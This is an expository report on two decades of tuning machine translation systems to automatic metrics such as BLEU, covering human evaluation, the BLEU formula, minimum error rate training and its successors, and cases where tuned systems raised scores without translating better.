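# Tuning Machine Translation to Automatic Metrics: What Two Decades Showed

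## Translation systems, human judgement and the BLEU score

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. People who build translation systems need to know whether a new version translates better than the last, and they depend on human readers to judge this, which is slow and expensive. In 2001, researchers at IBM proposed BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), a formula that compares a system's output with professional translations and produces a number between 0 and 1. BLEU is an automatic metric, a program that scores a translation's quality without a human judge.

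At first developers used BLEU only to check their translation systems. From 2003 they also used it to build them, with algorithms that adjusted a system's settings to raise its BLEU score on a small sample of text. Researchers have since replaced BLEU with neural networks trained on human ratings, and they optimise translation systems for those networks' scores too. This practice has produced more than twenty years of published results on the general problem of what happens to something people care about when they optimise a proxy for it.

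### Two families of translation system

A statistical translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their human translations. Debates of the European Parliament, which exist in many languages, were a common source. Software works out which words in each pair correspond, extracts short phrases that match, and counts how often each pairing occurs to build a table of phrase translations with probabilities. A second component, the language model, learns from text in the target language alone which words tend to follow which, and so favours output that reads naturally. To translate a new sentence, a search program (the decoder) cuts it into phrases, tries many translations and orderings of them, and keeps the combination with the highest total score. That total is a weighted sum of the components' scores, so the output depends heavily on the weights.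 Most entrants in the field's 2007 comparison used phrase-based systems of this kind, according to the list in *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007). A few used older rule-based technology such as Systran, which relied on dictionaries and grammars that linguists had written by hand.

A neural translation system uses a single network of numerical parameters for the whole task. One part of the network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Another part produces the translation from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, given the source and the words already produced, and a search procedure picks a likely continuation. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make each next word of a human translation more probable. Neural systems overtook statistical ones around 2016. Large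 language models, which also translate, generate text step by step in the same way.

Neither kind of basic training includes a measure of how good a whole translation is. Phrase counts and next-word probabilities reflect what translators wrote, piece by piece, so someone still has to judge the finished sentence.

### Judging a text that has no single right answer

A translator can render almost any sentence in several acceptable ways. For its 2005 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had four human translations, all acceptable, of a news sentence about a man named Orejuela on his way to a plane bound for Miami. Three use "appeared calm" and one uses "seemed quite calm"; three use "led" and one uses "escorted"; two end with "Miami, Florida" and two with "Miami in Florida". Papineni, the first author of BLEU, argued in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, a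 short account of the metric, that since there is no answer key, the collective judgement of human readers has to serve as the standard.

The questions that judges answered in the early 2000s go back to ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which began evaluating the translation systems it funded in 1991. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how, in 1992, the organisers asked a panel of professional translators to grade the output much as the US government grades human translators. They struggled to find enough experts who could spare a week or more, and the experts struggled to agree. The organisers replaced the panel with two simpler tasks for English speakers, who did not need to know the source language. For adequacy, judges assessed how much of the information in a professional translation they could find in the system's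 output. For fluency, they assessed whether the output read like good English, regardless of its meaning. In January 1994 thirty people, who also answered comprehension questions, made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day.

NIST, which ran yearly evaluations for a DARPA programme called TIDES, adopted both questions on five-point scales.

| Score | Adequacy: share of the reference's meaning that the output expresses | Fluency |
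|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Judges first saw only the output and rated its fluency. Then they saw a reference translation (a human translation of the same source text) and rated the output's adequacy against it. They never consulted the Chinese or Arabic original.

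Judges used the fluency and adequacy scales very differently. At WMT, the yearly Workshop (since 2016 Conference) on Machine Translation, research groups have translated a common test set and compared results since 2006. For *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) gave some WMT items to more than one judge. Two judges chose the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time, where guessing among five options would produce 20%. Agreement is usually measured with the kappa coefficient, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Judges who scored the same item twice gave it the same fluency score only 63% of the time. They had no guideline for how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from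 a 4, so many made up their own rules.

WMT therefore tried asking people to rank up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst. Kappa rose to 0.37, and the average time per sentence fell from 26 seconds to 20. Ranking became the only official method in 2011, but it created a new problem. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) explained that ranks are relative, so a system that happens to be compared with weak rivals more often looks better than it is. In 2016 WMT piloted direct assessment, in which a judge rates one translation at a time with a slider that maps to a 100-point scale. Judges rate long batches so that organisers can correct for harsh and lenient raters, and some batches contain deliberately damaged translations to expose careless ones. Later campaigns adopted this method, and MQM, in which professional translators mark each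 error, followed.

### What judging cost

The Linguistic Data Consortium organised the judging for NIST. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* (Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, 2007) reported that its assessors, typically college students, earned about $11 an hour and needed on average one minute per segment (roughly a sentence) to judge fluency and two to judge adequacy. At that pace, two assessors who each rate 1,000 segments from one system need 100 hours between them, which costs about $1,100 in pay. WMT relied largely on volunteers instead, and its 2007 campaign took 330 hours of their time.

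These sums are not enormous, and reference translations cost more. At the consortium's average price of $0.25 a word, a test set of 25,000 words with four references comes to about $25,000, and a batch takes six to eight weeks. But a developer can reuse references indefinitely, while human ratings apply only to the output that the judges read, so a changed system needs new ratings. A research group that wants to test several ideas a week cannot collect new ratings for each one at any realistic wage.

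Human scores were also hard to compare across evaluations. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that committees, texts and criteria changed so much from one evaluation to the next that nobody could say whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one.

DARPA had a further motive. Doddington (2002) wrote in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that regular evaluation had driven progress in other language technologies but was too slow and expensive to do so in translation. When IBM presented its formula at a TIDES meeting in July 2001, DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring service on it. Under the plan for the 2002 evaluation (NIST, 2002), participants emailed in their translations and usually received automatic scores within minutes, but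 they had to wait for human scores until a workshop more than five weeks after the deadline. In a footnote to the plan, NIST added that later evaluations might use automatic scoring alone if it proved adequate.

### How BLEU works

BLEU is based on the idea that a good machine translation resembles what professional translators write. The formula measures this resemblance using n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words in which punctuation marks count as words.

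For each n from 1 to 4, the program calculates a precision, pₙ, by counting the n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference translation and dividing by the total number of n-grams in the output. To stop a system from scoring well by repeating words, the program clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of the word "to" eighteen times would have a perfect p₁ for the Orejuela sentence. No reference for that sentence contains "to" more than three times, so clipping reduces p₁ to 3/18.

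Precision alone would favour very short output. The fragment "to Miami, Florida." matches the references perfectly at all four lengths, and it is useless as a translation. The standard remedy in information retrieval is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. Recall makes little sense with several references, because a good translation uses one of the alternative wordings and leaves out the others. BLEU has a brevity penalty (BP) instead. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference closest to it in length, then

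BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

For the five-token fragment, with r = 18, the penalty is e^(−2.6), so the score drops from 1 to 0.07. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty because the extra words already lower the precisions.

The full score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn counted the matches for one system's translation of the Orejuela sentence. The 18-token output, "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ...", is ungrammatical after the first comma.

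| n | n-grams in the output | Matches after clipping | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Three tokens have no match at n = 1. No reference contains "when" or "taken", and the second comma is clipped because no reference has more than one. The three matching 4-grams are "to the American plane", "to Miami, Florida" and "Miami, Florida." with its full stop. The closest reference also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4), or about 0.42. Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and report 42 BLEU.

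That is a respectable score for a sentence with no subject and a missing verb. All seven Arabic-to-English entries that Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn plotted from the 2005 NIST evaluation scored between 0.38 and 0.52 on the whole test set. The example also shows how literal the matching is. "Taken to the plane" is a good way to say "led to the plane", yet BLEU gives "taken" the same credit as a random word. This weakness mattered more once developers began to optimise for the score.

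The BLEU score of a single sentence deserves little weight, and the definition does not require one. The program finds matches sentence by sentence, but it adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and it computes the brevity penalty once, from the total lengths. This pooling lets individual sentences run a little short. It also avoids a problem with the geometric mean, which gives a single sentence a score of zero if it has no matching 4-gram, however many of its words match.

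Doddington worried about the same sensitivity and designed a variant for NIST with an arithmetic average, extra weight for rarer n-grams and a gentler penalty for small differences in length. The variant matched adequacy ratings somewhat better than BLEU did on the four collections he studied, but BLEU became the standard.

### What it means to correlate with human judgement

The case for BLEU has always been that its n-gram counts correlate with human judgements of translation quality. Researchers check this correlation at two levels.

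At the system level, each translation system has one metric score for the whole test set and one average human score. Pearson's correlation coefficient is 1 if these pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient compares only the order of the systems: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If the metric and human rankings of six systems differ only by a swap of two neighbours, ρ is 0.94.

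At the sentence level (also called the segment level), a metric has to predict which of two translations of the same sentence people prefer. WMT has measured how well metrics do this with versions of Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs on which the metric and the judge agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. A metric that agrees with the judge on six pairs in ten has a τ of only 0.2.

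Papineni and colleagues at IBM first validated BLEU at the system level. They took 50 sentences from Chinese documents and five translations of each, three by machine systems and two by people. Twenty judges, half of them native English speakers who knew no Chinese and half native Chinese speakers who knew English, rated the 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the first group's ratings and 0.96 with the second's. The researchers then repeated the test with translations from Arabic (0.98) and with ARPA's 1994 data for French and Spanish, and found similarly high correlations.

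These high correlations come from very few data points. Each test had five or six "systems", at least one of them a human translator, so a metric could achieve much of its correlation just by ranking people above machines. Doddington's analysis is more informative because it separates the two. Among machine systems, the correlations were above 0.9 in every comparison but one. Among professional translators, they were much lower, even though judges found a similar spread of quality. BLEU could distinguish bad translations from better ones but was far less useful for comparing good ones.

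In a larger study at Microsoft, Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that the two correlated closely when the test data stayed the same or the files were large enough. One explanation she offered was that judges without enough context or expertise may themselves fall back on something close to n-gram matching. The NIST procedure would encourage this, since its adequacy judges compared the output with a reference translation, as BLEU does.

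*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. For machine translation, most system-level correlations were 0.70 or higher, but those for individual texts were poor. This is partly because BLEU overrates some sentences and underrates others, and over thousands of sentences these errors largely cancel, as do inconsistencies in human judgement. But averaging removes only random errors. If a metric consistently favours one kind of system, a bigger test set will make the wrong ranking look more certain. The review's figures for English-to-German news at WMT may reflect such a bias. The correlation between BLEU and human rankings was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014, which makes it hard to predict how far to trust BLEU on the next set of systems.

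### BLEU as a proxy

BLEU's inventors made modest claims for it. Papineni presented it as a tool for developers, who need to "weed out bad ideas from good ones" every day and cannot assemble a panel of human judges each time. Human judgement remained the final test. The WMT organisers held the same view for years, and Bojar and colleagues called automatic metrics "at best a proxy for what we really care about", meaning that a metric score is a measurable substitute for translation quality. Reiter compared such proxies to surrogate endpoints in medicine, as when a trial of an AIDS drug measures the amount of virus in the blood rather than whether patients live longer or better.

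Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, even if it was reliable when people only observed it. Suppose a developer tries many changes to a system and keeps whichever ones raise BLEU. Some of these changes improve the translations, but others raise the score only through a quirk of the formula, leaving quality unchanged or lowering it. Proxy drift is the widening gap between a metric's score and human-judged quality as developers optimise systems for that metric.

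Researchers foresaw some of this. Papineni likened the brevity penalty to a cheating detector, and Doddington hoped that giving rare n-grams extra weight would make gaming harder. Both had fairly crude tricks in mind, such as very short output or strings of common words. The early correlations could not have revealed subtler ones, because they came from human translators and from systems not yet tuned to BLEU. In 2003 Franz Josef Och published an algorithm that did this tuning automatically.

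## Minimum error rate training: setting a system's weights by its score

A statistical system ranks its candidate translations by a weighted sum. Och's algorithm, minimum error rate training (MERT), searches for the weights that give the system the best score on an automatic metric, leaving the phrase table and the language model unchanged. Researchers call this step tuning. In *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, a review of twelve years of research on tuning, Neubig and Watanabe (2016) called it a fundamental part of virtually all modern systems. MERT was still the most widely used method at the time.

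Tuning requires a separate sample of text, the development set, which typically has about a thousand sentences with reference translations. A developer cannot reuse the parallel corpus used to build the phrase table, because the table contains long phrases copied from that corpus. Weights tuned on the same sentences would heavily favor those phrases, which rarely appear in new text.

### The log-linear model

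Each component of a system contributes one or more features. A feature h is a number that describes a candidate translation e of a source sentence f. It might be the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives e, the logarithm of the phrase probabilities, a measure of how far phrases have moved from their original order, or simply the number of words in e. The system multiplies each of its m features by a weight w and adds up the results:

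score(e, f) = w₁h₁(e, f) + w₂h₂(e, f) + … + wₘhₘ(e, f)

The same weights apply to every sentence. A higher weight on the language model makes the output read more naturally but ties it less closely to the source. A higher weight on the word count makes the output longer. Without this word-count weight, the system would be biased towards short translations, because every extra word lowers the probability that a language model gives a sentence.

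Och and Ney (2002) proposed this design in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, adapting it from work by Papineni and others on language understanding. Earlier statistical systems multiplied two probabilities, one from the language model and one from the translation model, as Bayes' rule prescribes. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum in which both weights equal 1. The rule gives the best translation only if both probabilities are the true ones. Och and Ney argued that the estimates used in practice were poor approximations, so other weights might work better. A weighted sum can also include features that are not probabilities, such as the number of words that match an ordinary dictionary.

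To set the weights, Och and Ney converted the scores into probabilities:

p(e | f) = exp(score(e, f)) / Σ exp(score(e′, f))

The denominator sums over all possible translations e′ of f. Apart from that denominator, the logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the features, so the model is called log-linear. Och and Ney then fitted the weights by likelihood, choosing those that made the human translations in the development set as probable as possible. The likelihood has only one optimum, so a procedure that keeps improving the likelihood will reach that optimum from any starting point.

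Summing over all possible translations is infeasible, so they approximated the sum using an n-best list, the n translations of a sentence that the system scores highest. The human translation was often missing from that list, so they replaced it with the candidate that had the fewest word errors relative to any of the references.

The method worked well on Verbmobil, a collection of German and English conversations about appointments and travel. Fitting the weights of four features, instead of leaving them all at 1, raised BLEU on the 251 test sentences from 43.9 to 49.7. A human examiner also graded each sentence for errors, and the average error rate fell from 35.9% to 32.5%. With three more features, BLEU reached 55.2 and the average error rate fell to 28.8%. Both measures improved even though the weights had not been fitted to BLEU or to the examiner's grades.

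Likelihood is still only loosely connected to what a user sees, which is just the top candidate. Raising the probability of a good translation from 1% to 10% greatly increases likelihood, even if a bad translation stays on top at 50%. Likelihood also doesn't distinguish between a candidate that differs from the target by a comma and one that is nonsense. Och and Ney closed by suggesting optimising the error rate directly, as speech recognition researchers were already doing.

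### Why the metric has no useful gradient

Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, did so. Let êₛ(w) be the candidate for sentence s that scores highest under weights w, and let E(rₛ, êₛ(w)) be the number of errors in it when compared with the reference rₛ. MERT looks for the weights that minimise the total over the development set:

Σₛ E(rₛ, êₛ(w))

The error count can't be minimised in the usual way, which is to use the gradient to find the direction in which a function falls fastest and take a small step that way. A small change in the weights changes every candidate's score slightly, but the same candidate usually stays on top, so the output and the error count don't change. This makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. When a weight crosses certain values, another candidate takes the lead and the error count jumps. The error surface therefore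 consists of flat regions separated by vertical steps, and it usually has many separate low points.

### The line search

Och's solution uses the fact that candidate scores are linear in the weights, even though the error count is not. Suppose the program changes only one weight, by an amount γ, and holds the others fixed. The score of a candidate is then a + γb, where a is its score under the current weights and b is the value of the feature whose weight is changing. If that feature is the word count, b is the candidate's length. On a graph with γ along the horizontal axis, each candidate is a straight line. (When several weights change together in a fixed proportion, the lines are still straight, and b combines the features involved.)

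For any γ, the system outputs the candidate whose line is highest there. As γ increases, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, and the highest segments form a chain called the upper envelope. Many candidates never appear in it because at every γ some other line is higher. To find the envelope, the program sorts the lines by slope and goes through them in order, computing where each one crosses its predecessor and discarding those that never reach the top. For K candidates this takes time proportional to K log K, nearly all of it for sorting.

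Each segment of the envelope belongs to one candidate, whose number of errors is known. This gives the sentence's error count for every possible γ, without trying any of them. The program does the same for each sentence in the development set, merges all the crossing points into one ordered list, and goes through the list in order, adjusting the total error count wherever a sentence's top-scoring candidate changes.

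In a small example, the development set has two sentences with three candidates each. For sentence 1, the lines are 2 − γ (3 errors), 2 (1 error) and 1 + γ (2 errors). For sentence 2, they are 1 (2 errors), 2γ − 2 (0 errors) and γ − 1. The last candidate's errors do not matter because its line is never the highest. It lies below the line 1 until γ reaches 2, and by then 2γ − 2 has passed both.

| Range of γ | Top candidate, sentence 1 | Top candidate, sentence 2 | Total errors |
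|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2 − γ (3 errors) | 1 (2 errors) | 5 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 (1 error) | 1 (2 errors) | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 + γ (2 errors) | 1 (2 errors) | 4 |
| Above 1.5 | 1 + γ (2 errors) | 2γ − 2 (0 errors) | 2 |

The range from 0 to 1 is a local minimum, because the total rises from 3 to 4 at γ = 1 and to 5 below 0. A search that started at γ = 0.5 and moved in small steps would stay in that range. Och's line search computes the total for every range and moves γ past 1.5. Sentence 1 gets a worse translation there than at γ = 0.5, but the total still falls because sentence 2 improves by more.

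However, the search is exact only along a single line. MERT searches along each weight in turn, makes the change that reduces errors the most, and repeats until no single change helps. Changing two or more weights at once might still reduce errors further, and Galley and Quirk (2011) noted in *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* that even perfect line searches may never find the best point. The standard precaution is to restart from random weights, often around twenty times, and keep the best result.

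Galley and Quirk also built an algorithm that finds the best weights for a given set of n-best lists. With N candidates for each of S sentences, there are Nˢ combinations of one winner per sentence, and most of them are impossible under any single set of weights. The algorithm tries the combinations in order of increasing error and uses linear programming to test whether some weights could produce each one. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences, so for a development set of realistic size they had to use an approximate version, which still beat Och's search on a WMT 2010 task.

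With BLEU, the program cannot add up sentence scores as it adds up errors, because BLEU pools n-gram counts over the whole test set. Instead it stores nine numbers for each candidate: the matches and totals for the four n-gram lengths, and the length of the reference. Whenever γ passes a crossing point, the program subtracts the old winner's numbers from the running totals, adds the new winner's and recomputes BLEU. Neubig and Watanabe define the error in this case as 1 − BLEU. MERT can thus optimise exactly the BLEU score that researchers report, including its brevity penalty.

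### Decoding again

So far the candidates have been fixed, but an n-best list holds a tiny fraction of the translations a system could produce, and its contents depend on the weights used to generate it. MERT therefore alternates between decoding and line search. The decoder translates the development set with the current weights and produces n-best lists, and the line search finds better weights for those lists. The decoder then translates the set again with the new weights, and the program merges the new candidates with the old ones. The process ends when no new candidates appear or when it reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

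The early rounds can go badly wrong. If every candidate on the initial lists is too short, as in an example from Neubig and Watanabe, the search may put a huge weight on length because that selects the longest candidates available. The decoder then produces translations that are far too long. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) measured a collapse of this kind in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. On a Chinese-to-English development set with 50-best lists, their system's score fell by more than 27 BLEU points in the first round of MERT. The system needed about five rounds to recover, since the search could not avoid the bad translations until they had entered the lists.

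This is a small example of the report's larger problem. The search could only compute BLEU on the listed candidates, as a stand-in for BLEU on the system's real output, and it chose weights that scored excellently on the candidates but very badly on the real output. MERT could correct the error because running the decoder again is easy. There is no comparably easy way to check BLEU itself against human readers.

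### What Och found, and what he assumed

Och trained a Chinese-to-English system several times with different criteria, including likelihood, word error rate and BLEU, and scored each version on a separate test set with all the metrics. Each version generally did best on the metric it was trained on. Training for BLEU produced a higher BLEU score than training for likelihood, but a worse word error rate.

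Word error rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. It penalises differences in word order much more than BLEU does. If the reference is "he left early this morning" and the output is "this morning he left early", the word error rate is 80%, because the output needs four edits and the reference has five words. For BLEU, all five words match and so do three of the four two-word sequences. The metrics also treat length differently. A system can avoid insertion errors by leaving out doubtful words, but BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is too short. The likelihood method, at least in the form Och and Ney had used, was also somewhat biased towards word error rate, because they picked its target translations by counting word errors.

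So the choice of metric affected the kind of translations a system produced, as well as the size of the reported improvement. Before 2003, researchers could report several automatic scores as rough measures of the same quality, as Och and Ney did when all of their scores improved together. Och's table made that harder because a gain on one metric could come with a loss on another, and researchers then had to choose which metric to rely on.

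Och explicitly assumed that training on a metric that agrees better with human judgement will give better translations. This made metric research more important, since any advance in measurement should lead directly to better systems. Automatic scores cannot test this assumption, and neither can a metric's agreement with human judges on systems not tuned to it. Researchers later tested it by tuning the same system to different metrics and asking people to compare the results.

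### Luck in tuning

Because MERT uses random restarts, two runs on the same system can end with different weights. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) ran MERT 300 times on each of two Chinese-to-English systems, an ordinary phrase-based system and one using hierarchical phrases, which can contain gaps for other phrases. The hierarchical system scored 1.5 BLEU higher on average, 49.9 against 48.4. The standard deviation between runs on the test set was 0.5 for the phrase-based system and 0.4 for the hierarchical one, so their ranges overlapped, and an unlucky pair of runs would have made the hierarchical system look no better or even worse.

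The same runs' scores varied much less on the development set, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. MERT was finding different weights that scored almost equally well on the development sentences but not on new ones.

Chance variation between tuning runs was more likely to mislead researchers when improvements were small. Clark and colleagues also tuned two German-to-English systems 50 times each, and the average scores differed by only 0.2 BLEU. They showed that a researcher who ran MERT once per system could have reached very different conclusions. With a lucky run for the baseline and an unlucky one for the new system, a significance test gave p = 0.95, no sign of a difference. With the luck reversed, it gave p = 0.003, which most journals would accept as strong evidence. Researchers nonetheless commonly ran MERT only once per system. Clark and colleagues recommended at least three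 runs. They suspected that researchers trusted only gains above 1 BLEU partly because they were tacitly aware that smaller ones often failed to replicate.

Much of the apparent progress in BLEU during these years may therefore have been noise from the optimiser. Running the optimiser more times can show whether a gain in BLEU is reliable, but not whether the translations are better.

### Lattices, margins and pairs

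MERT's other practical limit was the number of weights. With more than a couple of dozen features, the line search tended to miss good weights. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, demonstrated this on synthetic data. They generated 500 artificial sentences with 100 random candidates each, scored the candidates with a chosen set of weights, and tested whether MERT could recover those weights. As they raised the number of features from 10 to 1,000, the weights MERT found resembled the chosen ones less and less. This task was easier than real translation, since the scores contained no noise and were a linear function of the features.

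Three later methods addressed different weaknesses of MERT. Macherey and colleagues kept the objective and the line search but replaced the n-best list with a lattice, a graph in which every path from start to finish is a translation. Because paths share parts, a fairly small lattice can hold many candidates. Their lattices corresponded to n-best lists of more than 10²⁷ entries.

There are too many lines to draw one at a time, so the program works through the graph from the start and keeps, at each junction, an upper envelope of the partial translations that lead there. Extending them all by the same phrase adds the same line to each, which cannot change their order, so the program can permanently discard any partial translation that has dropped below the envelope. Macherey and colleagues proved that the final envelope never has more segments than the graph has connections.

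With lattices, the drop after the first round shrank from 27 BLEU points to less than 0.5, and tuning finished in five rounds. Test scores also rose, from 42.8 to 43.7 for Arabic to English, 35.1 to 37.6 for English to Chinese, and 27.0 to 27.6 for Chinese to English. Scores on the development data hardly changed for the two Chinese tasks, so the gain came from weights that carried over better to new text. The systems still had only 20 to 30 features, though.

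MIRA, the margin infused relaxed algorithm, can handle thousands of weights. It came from general machine learning, and groups led by Taro Watanabe and David Chiang adapted it to translation in 2007 and 2008. MIRA goes through the development set one sentence at a time and compares two candidate translations that the system already scores highly, one with a good metric score and one with a bad one. The system should score the good candidate higher by at least the difference in their metric scores. If it does not, MIRA changes the weights just enough to correct this. Since BLEU is unreliable for a single sentence, Chiang's version computes it together with the system's recent translations of other sentences.

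MIRA required a different software architecture from MERT, and few groups adopted it. In the proceedings of the field's main 2010 conference, Hopkins and May counted 15 papers that tuned with MERT and one that used MIRA. They designed their own method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), so that anyone with a working MERT program could add it in a few hours. PRO keeps MERT's loop of decoding and merging lists but replaces the line search with an ordinary classifier.

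In one example from the PRO paper, a system with two features translates the French sentence "il ne va pas". The candidate "he goes not" has feature values (2, 4) and a metric score of 0.28, while "she not go" has (6, 1) and 0.12. Subtracting the worse candidate's features from the better one's gives (−4, 3), which PRO labels as a positive example. The reverse, (4, −3), is a negative one. PRO trains a classifier to find weights that separate the positive differences from the negative ones. The weights (−2, 1) do so here, giving the first candidate a score of 0 and the second −11. In actual tuning, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates for each sentence, drops those whose metric scores differ by less than 0.05, and keeps the 50 with the largest metric differences.

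In the artificial test, PRO recovered the secret weights almost perfectly even with 1,000 features. On real systems with 15 to 19 features, it did about as well as MERT and MIRA across three language pairs. Over five repetitions on an Urdu-to-English system, its final test score also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.05 BLEU compared with 0.13 for MERT. PRO still depends on random sampling. *APRO* (Dreyer and Dong, 2015) removes that source of variation by ranking all pairs, which gives the same result on every run from the same starting weights.

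PRO gave up one of MERT's advantages, which was optimising BLEU directly. PRO has to decide which of two candidates is better, so it needs a score for a single sentence, and BLEU is often zero at that level. Hopkins and May instead used BLEU+1, which adds one to the counts for sequences of two or more words. BLEU+1 approximates BLEU, which itself approximates translation quality, and the difference between the two scores later turned out to make some systems produce translations that were too short.

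### How much a few weights can exploit

The small number of weights also limited how far a MERT-tuned system could sacrifice translation quality for a higher BLEU score. MERT could not add a phrase to the table or change the probability of a word. It could only change the relative weights of components that people had designed to model translation, and the same weights applied to every sentence. For example, padding each translation with a common four-word phrase might produce a few extra matches, but no combination of the usual weights would make a system do that.

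The first visible effect of giving systems thousands of features was ordinary overfitting. When Hopkins and May expanded their phrase-based Urdu system from 15 features to 2,250, the BLEU score with PRO tuning rose from 20.4 to 21.6 on the development set but went from 18.2 to 18.1 on the test set. (They were comparing algorithms and asked readers not to judge the feature sets by these figures. For Arabic, extra features did help on the test set.) A separate test set shows overfitting clearly, because weights that fit the peculiarities of 923 development sentences do not help with others. It does not protect against exploiting the metric, because a pattern in the output that raises BLEU without improving the translation will raise BLEU on the test set too.

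Even in a 15-feature system, the weight on the word count had a strong influence on BLEU. It largely determines how long the output is, and BLEU's brevity penalty depends only on length.

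## How tuned systems raised BLEU without translating better

Texts of very different quality can have the same BLEU score. In a 2006 paper, Callison-Burch and colleagues used the garbled sentence about Orejuela's flight to Miami to show how many such texts there can be. Ten of the sentence's 17 two-word sequences occur in a reference translation. Cutting the sentence at the other seven breaks up no matching n-gram and leaves eight pieces, among them "Appeared calm", "he was" and "to the American plane". Reordering the pieces does not lower the score, so at least 8! = 40,320 versions of the sentence score as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". In general, an output of k words with b matching two-word sequences has at least (k − b)! such orderings. For some sentences from one of the best-scoring systems of 2005, the number was above 10⁷³.

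Replacing an unmatched word such as "taken" would create still more versions. BLEU also gives all words the same weight, so a missing name lowers the score no more than a missing "the".

A real system would rarely produce such scrambled text, because its language model would give it a very low score. The number of orderings also shrinks as the output gets closer to a reference, because there are fewer places to cut. But BLEU does little to steer tuning away from the bad versions of a sentence, so the system's other components have to do that.

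### Two systems that BLEU underrated

In NIST's 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU score. It was produced with help from people who knew only English, who chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel corpus, and most of their developers had tuned them to BLEU with MERT.

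In one sentence, the edited entry had "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling". BLEU gives no credit for either substitution. A statistical system's version had about as many matching n-grams but left out the boycott. The two judges gave the edited version 5 and 4 for adequacy and the statistical one 3 and 2.

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU with human scores using R², the square of Pearson's correlation, which is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line relation with BLEU accounts for. Including the edited entry lowered R² from 0.87 to 0.14 for adequacy and from 0.742 to 0.002 for fluency. With only seven data points, a single outlier can lower R² this much, and one could object that a partly human translation is not a valid test of a metric for machine translation.

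The second case avoids that objection. The researchers compared the rule-based system Systran with two statistical systems on French-to-English parliamentary debates. They trained one statistical system on the full corpus and the other on 1/64 of it, a fraction chosen so that the second system's BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and preferred Systran to the weaker statistical system, even though Systran had the lower BLEU score.

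Callison-Burch and colleagues inferred that BLEU is more reliable for comparing similar systems than different ones. Similar systems tend to make similar mistakes and word choices, so BLEU's flaws affect their scores about equally and mostly cancel out in a comparison. Systran's wording came from dictionaries and grammars, while the statistical systems copied phrases from the same kind of text as the references. They therefore advised against using BLEU to compare systems with radically different designs. They still considered it suitable for tracking changes to a single system and for tuning weights until someone proposed a better metric. They also suggested revisiting research that others had dismissed because it failed to raise BLEU, such as work on choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word.

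Neither case isolates the effect of tuning, because the underrated systems differed from the others in much more than whether they used MERT. NIST (2006) kept BLEU as the official metric for its next evaluation but noted that how to measure translation quality was still a research topic.

### Long output that pays for short output

The 2006 advice still allowed BLEU to be used for its original purpose, comparing versions of one system. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008), Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues described failures even in these comparisons. They traced most of the failures to the brevity penalty, which compares the total length of the output with the total length of the references.

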